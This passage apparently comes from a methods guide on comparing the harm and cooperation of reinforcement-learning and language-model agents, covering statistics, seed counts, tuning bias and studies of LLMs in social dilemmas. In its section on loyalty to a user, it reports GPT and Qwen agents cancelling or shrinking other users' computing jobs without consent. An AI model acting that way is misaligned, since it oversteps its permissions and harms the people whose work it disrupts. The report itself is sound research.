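1. **Variances.** For each agent, subtract the mean from every run, square the results, add them up and divide by 4, which is one less than the number of runs. This gives 0.10/4 = 0.025 for the baseline and 0.40/4 = 0.1 for the treatment.
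2. **Standard error.** Divide each variance by the number of runs, add the two and take the square root: √(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.158. This is roughly how much the difference would vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment.
3. **Critical value.** With very many runs, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Five runs give only a rough idea of the variances, so the interval has to be wider. Welch's formula for the "degrees of freedom" gives 0.025²/(0.005²/4 + 0.02²/4) ≈ 5.9, for which the critical value is 2.46.
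4. **Interval.** 0.4 ± 2.46 × 0.158 runs from about 0.01 to 0.79.

If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided the results of individual runs roughly follow a bell curve.

The interval excludes zero, so there is some evidence that the treatment reduced harm, but very little that it halved harm. Even if the baseline's true average were exactly 0.8, the interval would allow a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 99%. The result is also fragile, because the interval would include zero (−0.02 to 0.78) if the treatment's first run had produced 0.6 harms instead of 0.5. With the same variances, the researchers would need about 50 runs of each agent to narrow the interval to between 0.3 and 0.5, which would put the reduction at roughly 38% to 63%.

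The average also hides the treatment's third run, which did more harm than the average baseline run. Someone who deploys a single trained agent could get that one. More runs would narrow the interval around the mean, but the agents would still vary as much, so it helps to publish every run or report how often the treatment does less harm. The treatment does less harm in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of a treatment run with a baseline run, more in three and the same in one.

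If the two agents shared a seed in each run, the researchers could analyse the differences within pairs, which are 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The interval then narrows to between 0.14 and 0.66, because both agents did badly in run 3 and pairing removes that shared bad luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With one seed for both, a larger network uses more random numbers when it is initialised, so the two agents may face different starting positions. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports that researchers still commonly use independent seeds and treat a seed mainly as a way to reproduce a run. Pairing helps less when runs that start alike soon diverge, and researchers should decide whether to use it before they see which interval looks better.

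### How often small comparisons mislead

The clearest evidence comes from comparing an algorithm with itself, since any difference must then be due to chance. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The two learning curves looked like the work of different algorithms, and a statistical test over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one.)

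Colas and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five seeds on each side and got p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tested the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs already collected. With five runs, it gave false positives about 10% of the time when the algorithms were identical, twice the intended rate. They advise against it with fewer than 20 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* favors the bootstrap for most comparisons because it assumes less about the shape of the results, but also says that it fails with too few runs. For the five-run experiments common in this field, Welch's method seems safer.

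A small number of runs can also miss rare failures. In one test in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. Ten runs will miss such failures about 60% of the time, and the algorithm then looks better and more consistent than it is. This matters for an agent that is supposed to avoid harming others, because a design that produces one harmful agent in 20 may be unacceptable. Even if none of eight runs fails, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends up to 37%, by the calculation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

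Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a larger scale by training five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and checking what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. Most papers used three to ten runs, but reliable median scores took 50 to 100. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement from the medians and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. On another set of games, several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, where 50% would mean that neither method was more likely to win.

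To reduce the number of runs needed, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It works well for summarising many games with very different scores, but when measuring harm within a single game, it can remove the most harmful runs, which are the ones that matter. In the worked example, dropping each agent's highest and lowest runs would cut the treatment's average from 0.4 to 0.33 by ignoring its most harmful run.

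A simple formula gives the number of runs to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 0.05 threshold, when both agents vary between runs with standard deviation σ, researchers need about

runs per agent = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this kind of calculation to its own runs, which had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take 16 runs of each version, a gain of 3 points would take 44, and a gain of 2 points would take 99, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

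The weak point is σ, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot that by chance varied too little would lead researchers to plan seven runs when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests. This is practical for the experiments with robots, cats and orchards, because gridworld agents take little computation to train and the runs are independent. A laptop can complete them overnight.

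### Runs and episodes

Bussmann and colleagues trained their robot five times per setting, and each of those robots met the cat in many episodes. Their sample size for judging the method is five, because all the episodes of one trained robot use the same network. If training made that robot clumsy, it will be clumsy in every episode.

Suppose, for illustration, that harm varies between trained agents with a standard deviation of 0.3 and between episodes of the same agent with one of 0.5. The standard error of the average is

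√(0.3²/runs + 0.5²/(runs × episodes per run))

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.107 |

Testing five agents for ten times as long barely improves the estimate's precision, while testing ten agents briefly gives a more precise estimate from far fewer episodes. A researcher who treated the 5,000 episodes in the top row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.008, about 16 times too small. Similarly, seven agents that learn in one orchard count as one run, not seven, because they affect one another throughout training.

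Testing on many episodes is not enough to show that one training method is better than another if each method was trained only once. *TANDEM* (2026), which compares ways of training teams of agents, tests one trained policy per method on 100 episodes. Its statistical test therefore compares only those particular policies, as the paper acknowledges, and a second training run might rank the methods differently.

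In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared a network that had a memory with one that did not, and measured how much each source of variation contributed to the results. Agents had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid. He trained each network 30 times and retested every trained agent three times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the final success rate. Detecting the same gap took about 100 pairs when he reduced each run to a yes or no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, because 76% of the variation in the verdicts came from luck during testing. A verdict such as "this agent is safe for the cat" would probably lose information in the same way, so it is better to report the number of harms.

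### Unequal tuning

A team that has spent weeks adjusting its considerate agent and one afternoon on the baseline has given the treatment two advantages.

One of them is luck. Suppose the settings the team tries make no difference, so every version of the agent causes a true average of 0.8 harms per episode. Individual runs vary as much as the baseline's did in the worked example. The team tries each setting once and keeps the best.

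| Settings tried | Expected harms in the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.40 |

After 100 attempts, the team would have an agent that appears to have halved the harm but is no better than the baseline. Reporting the highest score an agent reached during training has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, partly because CURL's published score was chosen this way. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL.

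The other advantage, better settings, is real but unrelated to concern for others. One of Reveron-Fonseca's agents had an average success rate during training of 0.62 with the best of three learning rates and 0.12 with the worst. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a new algorithm tuned to land a simulated spacecraft can look much better than an untuned DQN, but no longer looks much better once the DQN is also tuned for that task.

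The same guide reruns a well-known comparison between two algorithms for controlling robots, SAC and DDPG. The original paper had favoured SAC based on five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's results varied more than the published ones, and a tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better when neither started with random exploration. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match to the published curves, although this doesn't show that the original researchers did so.

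Researchers can remove both advantages with a fixed procedure:

1. Give each agent the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of settings, runs per setting and training steps. If the baseline has one adjustable setting and the treatment has two, six values of the one can match three values of the first combined with two of the second.
2. Choose the best setting for each agent by a rule written down beforehand.
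3. Freeze those settings.
4. Train both agents again on seeds that played no part in the tuning, and report only these runs.

An agent that was merely lucky in tuning falls back to its true average when it is run on fresh seeds. Fresh seeds don't remove the benefit of better settings, so the baseline needs an equal tuning budget too. Mohamed and colleagues followed steps 2 to 4 with their eight held-out seeds. Even with this procedure, a small tuning budget may miss an agent's best settings, and many fresh runs then give a precise figure for settings that weren't the best.

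A self-interested baseline should have the settings that earn it the most reward, since that is all it is supposed to pursue. If researchers tune the other-regarding agent for low harm instead, they may choose a learning rate that makes it timid, which will look like concern for others. They can check for this by tuning the baseline a second time, for low harm. If the retuned baseline is nearly as harmless as the other-regarding agent, the settings explain much of the difference in harm between that agent and the original baseline.

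The caring weight w is also a setting, and the baseline doesn't have it. Trying ten weights and reporting only the best is therefore another form of selection. Researchers can avoid this by choosing w on the tuning seeds or by publishing the results for every weight they tried.

Similar problems arise with language models. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with this "winner's curse" in comparisons between a tuned system and an untuned default, and checks whether different ways of reporting scores correctly show which system is better.

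### Choosing outcomes and environments in advance

An experiment that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the two agents are identical (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Choosing the best-looking outcome afterwards therefore selects for luck, just as choosing the best-looking setting does.

The simplest protection is to name one main outcome before training and report the others alongside it. Researchers who want to test several outcomes can divide the significance threshold by the number of outcomes. The difference in harm in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.045, which would pass as the only test but not as one of four, where the threshold would be 0.0125. This correction is stricter than necessary when the outcomes move together, as the four at the start of this section tend to.

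Reveron-Fonseca's experiment is an example of a firm commitment. He suspected that his agent with a memory was succeeding partly because it could keep track of time, so he gave a clock to an agent without memory. His plan stated beforehand that he would credit memory only if the gap between the two agents was at least 15 points. He kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was final, and his software prevented them from being reopened for a different analysis. The gap was 3.3 points, compared with 25 in the original comparison.

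Researchers should choose the environments in advance too, because rankings can reverse between them. Henderson and colleagues compared the algorithms DDPG and TRPO on several simulated robots. DDPG scored about four times as high on a two-legged runner (5,037 compared with 1,255), but TRPO scored nearly twice as high on a one-legged hopper (2,965 compared with 1,632). The intervals did not overlap in either case. None of the seven safety methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested was best on all eight tasks. Hughes and colleagues found that the penalty that worked best for considerate agents differed between Cleanup and Harvest.

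An average over environments can hide such reversals. If a design prevents 0.6 harms per episode in one game and causes an extra 0.2 in another, the average is an improvement of 0.2, although the design increases harm in the second game. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises against relying on aggregate scores for this reason, and recommends comparing agents in environments they did not train in. Agarwal and colleagues combine games, which gives them more data for each comparison, but they also publish the full spread of scores.

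Adding environments helps only if each one tests something different. An orchard tests restraint and a river tests effort, while three orchards of different sizes mostly repeat one test. Running more seeds makes researchers surer of the result in the games they chose, but not surer that it will hold in other games.

### When the interval includes zero

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one observed, and that ten runs would cut this to 19%. When they did ten runs, p fell to 0.0037.

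*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws a negative claim made in an earlier draft. The draft reported that a training method for software agents succeeded in none of 14 attempts at one task, and concluded that training could not fix the problem. But those attempts reflected a single seed, and across five seeds the same training gave success rates from 0 to 0.86.

In work on other-regarding agents, researchers are most tempted to treat a nonsignificant difference as no difference when they discuss whether considering others reduces an agent's performance. Suppose the self-interested baseline earns 50 points and the other-regarding agent 47, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from −4 to 10. The loss isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 10 points, a fifth of what the baseline earns, so they don't show that the agent became considerate without losing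 performance.

To show that the loss is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, say 2 points, and then collect enough runs for the whole confidence interval to lie below that limit. An interval from −1 to 1.5 would support the claim. So would one from 0.5 to 1.5, because the loss, though statistically significant, is below 2 points.

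## When the default is not selfish: language model agents

A gridworld agent is selfish unless someone adds a term for others to its reward, so its default behaviour can serve as the self-interested baseline. A language model has no such default. It first learns to predict text written by people, who often share, take turns and return favours. Its developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. If a researcher asks the model to split ten coins and it offers five, either stage of training may be responsible. The model has no weight w on others' rewards that the researcher could set to 0 to see what it would offer if it were selfish.

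Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most language models favour equal splits in games where one player divides a sum. By their estimate, the models are more averse to inequality than people usually are in experiments. A model's default behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for either a selfish agent or a typical person. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that makes chatbots helpful also made them worse at imitating people.

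It is also less clear whose interest "self-interest" refers to. An assistant that books a restaurant table has no stake in the meal, but its user does. If it gets the last table by misleading another customer's assistant, it treats the other customer just as a selfish agent would, even though it gains nothing itself.

### Four possible baselines

Researchers have used four baselines for language models, and each answers a different question.

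| Baseline | What a difference from it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about goals | what an instruction or further training adds to the model's usual behaviour | the usual behaviour may already be generous |
| Instruction to maximise its own payoff | how much the stated goal changes behaviour | the model may ignore or misapply the instruction |
| Training on its own payoff | what a different training reward does when the prompt stays the same | the model may learn a habit for one game instead of a goal |
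| The unmodified game | what a change in the rules does when the model and its instructions stay the same | it does not measure concern for others |

Suppose a model gives away 10 of 20 coins by default, 2 when told to maximise its own payoff and 14 when told to consider others. The instruction to consider others adds 4 coins compared with the default and 12 compared with the selfish instruction. A developer deciding whether to add the instruction to a product needs the first figure, because users would otherwise get the default.

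### Checking that the model can pursue a payoff

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tested four OpenAI models in December 2022. The payoffs were tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its models, and the researchers promised to spend them on using the model.

Before the generosity tests, each model was tested on whether it would maximise its own payoff when nobody else was affected. In the "accept" version, the model received nothing unless it wrote down how many tokens it wanted, up to a maximum that varied from 10 to 1,000. In the "refuse" version, it received the maximum unless it wrote down how many to turn away. The best answer is the maximum in the "accept" version and 0 in the "refuse" version, so a model that always writes a large number, or always a small one, fails one of them.

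They then ran *dictator games*, in which the model could give any number of its tokens to another model, the experimenter or a charity. The table leaves out unintelligible answers.

| Model | Best answer, "accept" | Best answer, "refuse" | Median share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.3% |
| text-babbage-001 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 31% | 1.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 87% | 98% | 29.8% |

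The first two columns show that the three smaller models are not selfish agents, although they look almost perfectly selfish in the last column. A selfish agent would have taken the tokens when nobody else was involved. In the dictator games, text-ada-001 gave exactly 1 token in 95% of its choices, however many it had, which looks like a tendency to write "1".

The largest model, text-davinci-003, chose the highest payoff in 92% of the trials without a partner, so its gifts are less likely to be mistakes. It gave 32–36% to other models but only 22% to the experimenter and 24% to charity. A fixed caring weight w doesn't explain these gifts. The recipient gains exactly what the model gives up, so an agent with w below 1 should give nothing and an agent with w above 1 should give everything. A gift of 30% suggests that the model follows a norm about sharing, or that each extra token matters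 less as a player gets more of them.

Any study of generosity in language models needs this check, just as studies of animals need trials without a partner. A model that can't maximise a payoff when alone can't provide a self-interested baseline, and its errors may look like kindness or selfishness depending on which answers count as generous. The check is limited, however, because the tokens had no effect on the model's training, and "its payoff" was only a number that the prompt described as the model's.

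### What an instruction changes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a selfish instruction. Six copies of a model play ten rounds together. Each copy starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool every round. The target for the pool is 120 units, so an equal share is 20 each. If the group reaches the target by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

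At p = 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so paying in costs the player money and benefits nobody. In the earlier formula, C is positive and B is 0, so no caring weight, however high, makes paying worthwhile. The table gives the average payment per player at p = 0, over ten games per entry. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target. The neutral version removed such language, and the last version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

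| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid by default when paying was pointless. Huynh and colleagues changed the wording first and then the goal, so we can separate the two effects. For Claude Haiku 4.5, neutral wording lowered the payment by about 3 units, and the stated goal lowered it by almost 18 more.

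The instruction may simply have made the models think about payoffs, so we can't conclude that it turned generous models into selfish ones. At p = 0, every unit paid is also lost to the group, so a model told to maximise the group's total should stop paying too. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they would also need to test a group goal to separate these effects.

Researchers should check that a selfish instruction works before relying on it as a baseline. Grok 4.20, when told to be selfish, still gave away 36.7 of its 40 units, so a considerate treatment could increase its giving by at most 3.3 units.

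Even the models that followed the instruction at p = 0 did not become payoff maximisers in general. At p = 0.1, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody pays and 20 if everyone pays an equal share. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 each. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at p = 0.1 (7.7) to paying the equal share at p = 0.9 (20.1). Strong risk aversion could explain payments at p = 0.1, so p = 0, where there is no risk, is the cleaner test.

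In separate questions under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two strategies earned more at a given risk. They still paid about the same amount at low and high risk, so not knowing which strategy earned more does not fully explain their payments either.

The same instruction can also produce different behaviour in different models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for group games, first in words and then as computer code. They requested a "Selfish" attitude in half the prompts and a "Collective" one in the other half. Each attitude had four synonyms, such as "self-interested" or "altruistic", so that the results would not depend on a single word. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. The researchers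 ran every strategy against every possible sequence of group behaviour in a four-player game of seven rounds and recorded how often it cooperated.

| Model | Public goods: Selfish | Public goods: Collective | Collective risk: Selfish | Collective risk: Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 68% | 19% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 14% | 39% | 22% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9% | 67% | 24% | 91% |

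In the public goods game, the gap between the two attitudes was 60 percentage points for Claude and 25 for Gemini. Given the same Collective instruction, Gemini cooperated much more cautiously. Its typical strategy required all three other players to have cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's required only one. Because every prompt specified an attitude, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the Selfish prompts reducing cooperation and how much from the Collective prompts raising it.

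More cooperation did not always help the group. In this version of the collective-risk game, the total payoff is highest when exactly half the players contribute, so GPT's Collective strategies contributed more than the group needed.

### Training a selfish version

An instruction affects a model only while it is in the prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. A trained baseline is therefore more like the w = 0 agents in gridworlds.

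Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of Gemma2-2b, a small model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The selfish baseline was rewarded with its own payoff. A "utilitarian" version was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs (w = 1). A "deontological" version, named after the ethics of duty, was penalised for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Every version had the same prompt, which asked for the highest score. The researchers trained with five seeds.

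The prompt was the same for every version, so differences between them came from training. The utilitarian version shows this especially clearly, because its prompt asked for a high score for itself while its reward also counted the partner's score. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward and then on a moral one, and found that the models could unlearn a selfish strategy.

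A model trained on one game may have learned only which word to output. To test this, Tennant and colleagues used neutral labels for the two moves and tried the trained models in other games with different payoffs. Some of the moral strategies carried over to those games. A selfish baseline needs the same test, because a model that has learned "always choose the second option" will look selfish in the prisoner's dilemma but may act generously in a game where the second option is the generous one.

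Researchers can also train a baseline on examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated player would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, then trains a separate version of GPT-4o on each set of choices. The baseline's training examples are selfish by definition, but the model learns to copy choices instead of discovering which ones bring higher payoffs.

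### Changing the game instead of the agent

*CoopEval* keeps the selfish instruction fixed and changes the rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The baseline was each game played once without any additions. The other versions added a *mechanism*, a rule that can make cooperation pay even for a selfish player:

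- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and remember recent moves.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but see how a new partner has behaved. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, and they know in advance what it will do.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

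A contract can remove the dilemma. Take a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points, then cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The next table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

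| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. With contracts, the models earned 80% of what full cooperation would have earned, although their instructions were just as selfish. Their written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoff, which fits this explanation, though the stated reasons may not be what produced their choices.

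These differences measure the effect of the rules. As with the self-interested learners described earlier, cooperation under such rules is not evidence of concern for others. To test a considerate model, a researcher should compare it with a selfishly instructed one under the same rules, preferably without contracts, since the selfish model may already cooperate when contracts are available.

### Following a described preference

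The defecting models in *CoopEval* did what they were told, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would prefer without the instruction. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) examined both what models do when instructed and what they prefer without instruction, using *social value orientation*, the angle described earlier (w = tan φ).

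Their models played the *Centipede Game*. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player, or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass. After six passes the game ends, and the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. Perfectly selfish players who expect the same of each other would take the 75% at the first step.

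The payoffs determine how much a player must care about the other to pass. If the first player takes at the first step, they get 30 and the second player gets 10. If the first player passes and the second then takes, the first gets 20 and the second gets 60. The first player therefore loses 10 by passing and the second gains 50, which is worthwhile if w is above 0.2. At the fifth step, the player who passes loses 90 and the other gains 130, so w has to be above 0.69.

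Eight models first played without any stated preference, and their defaults varied widely. Three took almost every time. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the equal split, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third step onwards. If a researcher had used "GPT by default" as a baseline, updating from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 would have changed it.

The researchers then gave each model a set of human answers to six questions about dividing points, told it that these were its own choices and asked it to act accordingly. They did this with 56 answer profiles from a human sample. Models given more prosocial profiles were less likely to take at every step except the last step of the version that ends with nothing, where passing hurts both players. Models were also generally more likely to take later in the game, when passing requires a higher w.

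The models could therefore turn a described preference into suitable choices, but their own preferences were much harder to find. When the researchers asked the models the six questions directly, the answers changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt asked the model to make its own choice or predict a participant's. Predicting a participant's choice moved GPT-5.4 from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. On average, these scores showed no relationship to how the models played by default.

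A model's concern for others should count as a preference only if it persists when the prompt changes, appears in different tasks without a reminder, and varies with how much others gain and how much the model gives up. A considerate answer from a model instructed to be considerate doesn't show any of this. Reliable instruction-following may be enough for many products, but the model's behavior will then be considerate or selfish depending on its instructions.

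Matching the human average is weak evidence too. The profiles reduced the average distance between the models' choices and people's by 25% in the version that ends with nothing, but a player who decides by tossing a coin was still closer to people than six of the eight models.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a larger group. They placed copies of a model on a network of 625 players, each with four neighbours, and compared them with people who had played the same repeated game. Of nine models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, so they used it for the detailed comparison. Cooperation among its copies fell in the early rounds, then levelled off, as it had among people.

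| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Standard deviation between players | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |

The copies were much more like one another than people are, and they followed different rules from people. After a player defected, the relationship between its neighbours' cooperation and its next choice was the reverse of the human one. Making 20% of the players choose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but the rules still didn't match.

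The payoffs are another drawback when the game is used to test concern for others. A player gets 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperate, 10 if it defects against a cooperator, and 0 from any neighbour who defects. A player whose neighbours all defect therefore scores 0 whether or not it cooperates. Even a selfish player would have had no reason to avoid cooperating in those cases, which account for some of the cooperation.

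### Loyalty to a user

When an assistant acts for someone, we can treat the user's outcome as the agent's "own reward". An agent that serves only its user has w = 0 towards other users, and one that serves everybody equally has w = 1.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

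| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4–16 researchers | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing machines for four programmers | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth environment, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

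It would be easy to blame these gaps on agents putting their own users first, but the coordinator differs from the team in other ways. It sees every request and doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. The details suggest that much of the trouble came from poor coordination:

- **Inactivity.** As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never acts is not serving its user either.
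- **Unread messages.** In the group orders, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67%. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.
- **Failure to act.** In the clinic, telling every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from any caller and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%. This is higher than the coordinator's 84%, but the coordinator did not have these instructions.

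Some behaviour looks more like loyalty at other people's expense. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so the agents may have been making room for more important work. Paliskara and colleagues used a language model to judge consent and did not check its judgments against people's.

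To isolate the effect of loyalty, researchers would need to keep one agent per user, give the agents the same information and change only the instruction, from "serve your user" to "give every user's needs equal weight". The study includes a version of the check from 2022. In the first two environments, the researchers also tested an agent with one user and no competitors, which shows what it can achieve when nobody else needs the resource.

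Users may have reason to prefer a loyal agent even if everyone would be better off with considerate ones. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. Users tended to copy others who earned more. The next table shows the percentage of users with Collective assistants at the end, and the total payoff on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest possible).

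| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

When groups have four members, some happen to consist entirely of Collective assistants, and their success encourages others to copy them. This hardly ever happens in groups of 64, where a Selfish assistant can benefit from the others' restraint. Comparing only what each user earned would therefore have favoured the Selfish assistants, even as the total collapsed.

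### Wording and test recognition

A language model may have read hundreds of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard conclusion that a rational player defects. If it recognises the game, its choice may reflect what it has read and not how it would treat someone in an unfamiliar situation. In *CoopEval*, models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is so common in their training data. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise it from the payoffs.

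Wording matters even when the model doesn't recognise a test. Cook and colleagues shifted the models' preference for equal splits by hiding the social context of the choice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that models given an explicit moral context often failed to act on it when doing so lowered their payoff. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, found that giving models a human-like identity did not make them behave consistently like people in dictator games.

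Using the same wording for the baseline and the treatment is not enough, because wording can affect one more than the other. Suppose a model instructed to be selfish shares 10% of its points in a textbook dilemma and 40% when the same payoffs appear in a story about neighbours. A considerate version shares 60% in the textbook dilemma and 65% in the story.

| Wording | Selfish instruction | Considerate version | Difference |
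|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook dilemma | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Story about neighbours | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

The considerate agent shares more in both cases, but the difference is half as large in the story as in the textbook dilemma. A researcher who tested only the textbook dilemma would overstate what the design adds in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore choose several wordings in advance, run both agents on each, and report the differences separately, as they would for different environments. They should also shuffle the labels and the order of the options, and include a case like p = 0, in which neither a selfish nor a considerate agent has a reason to give.
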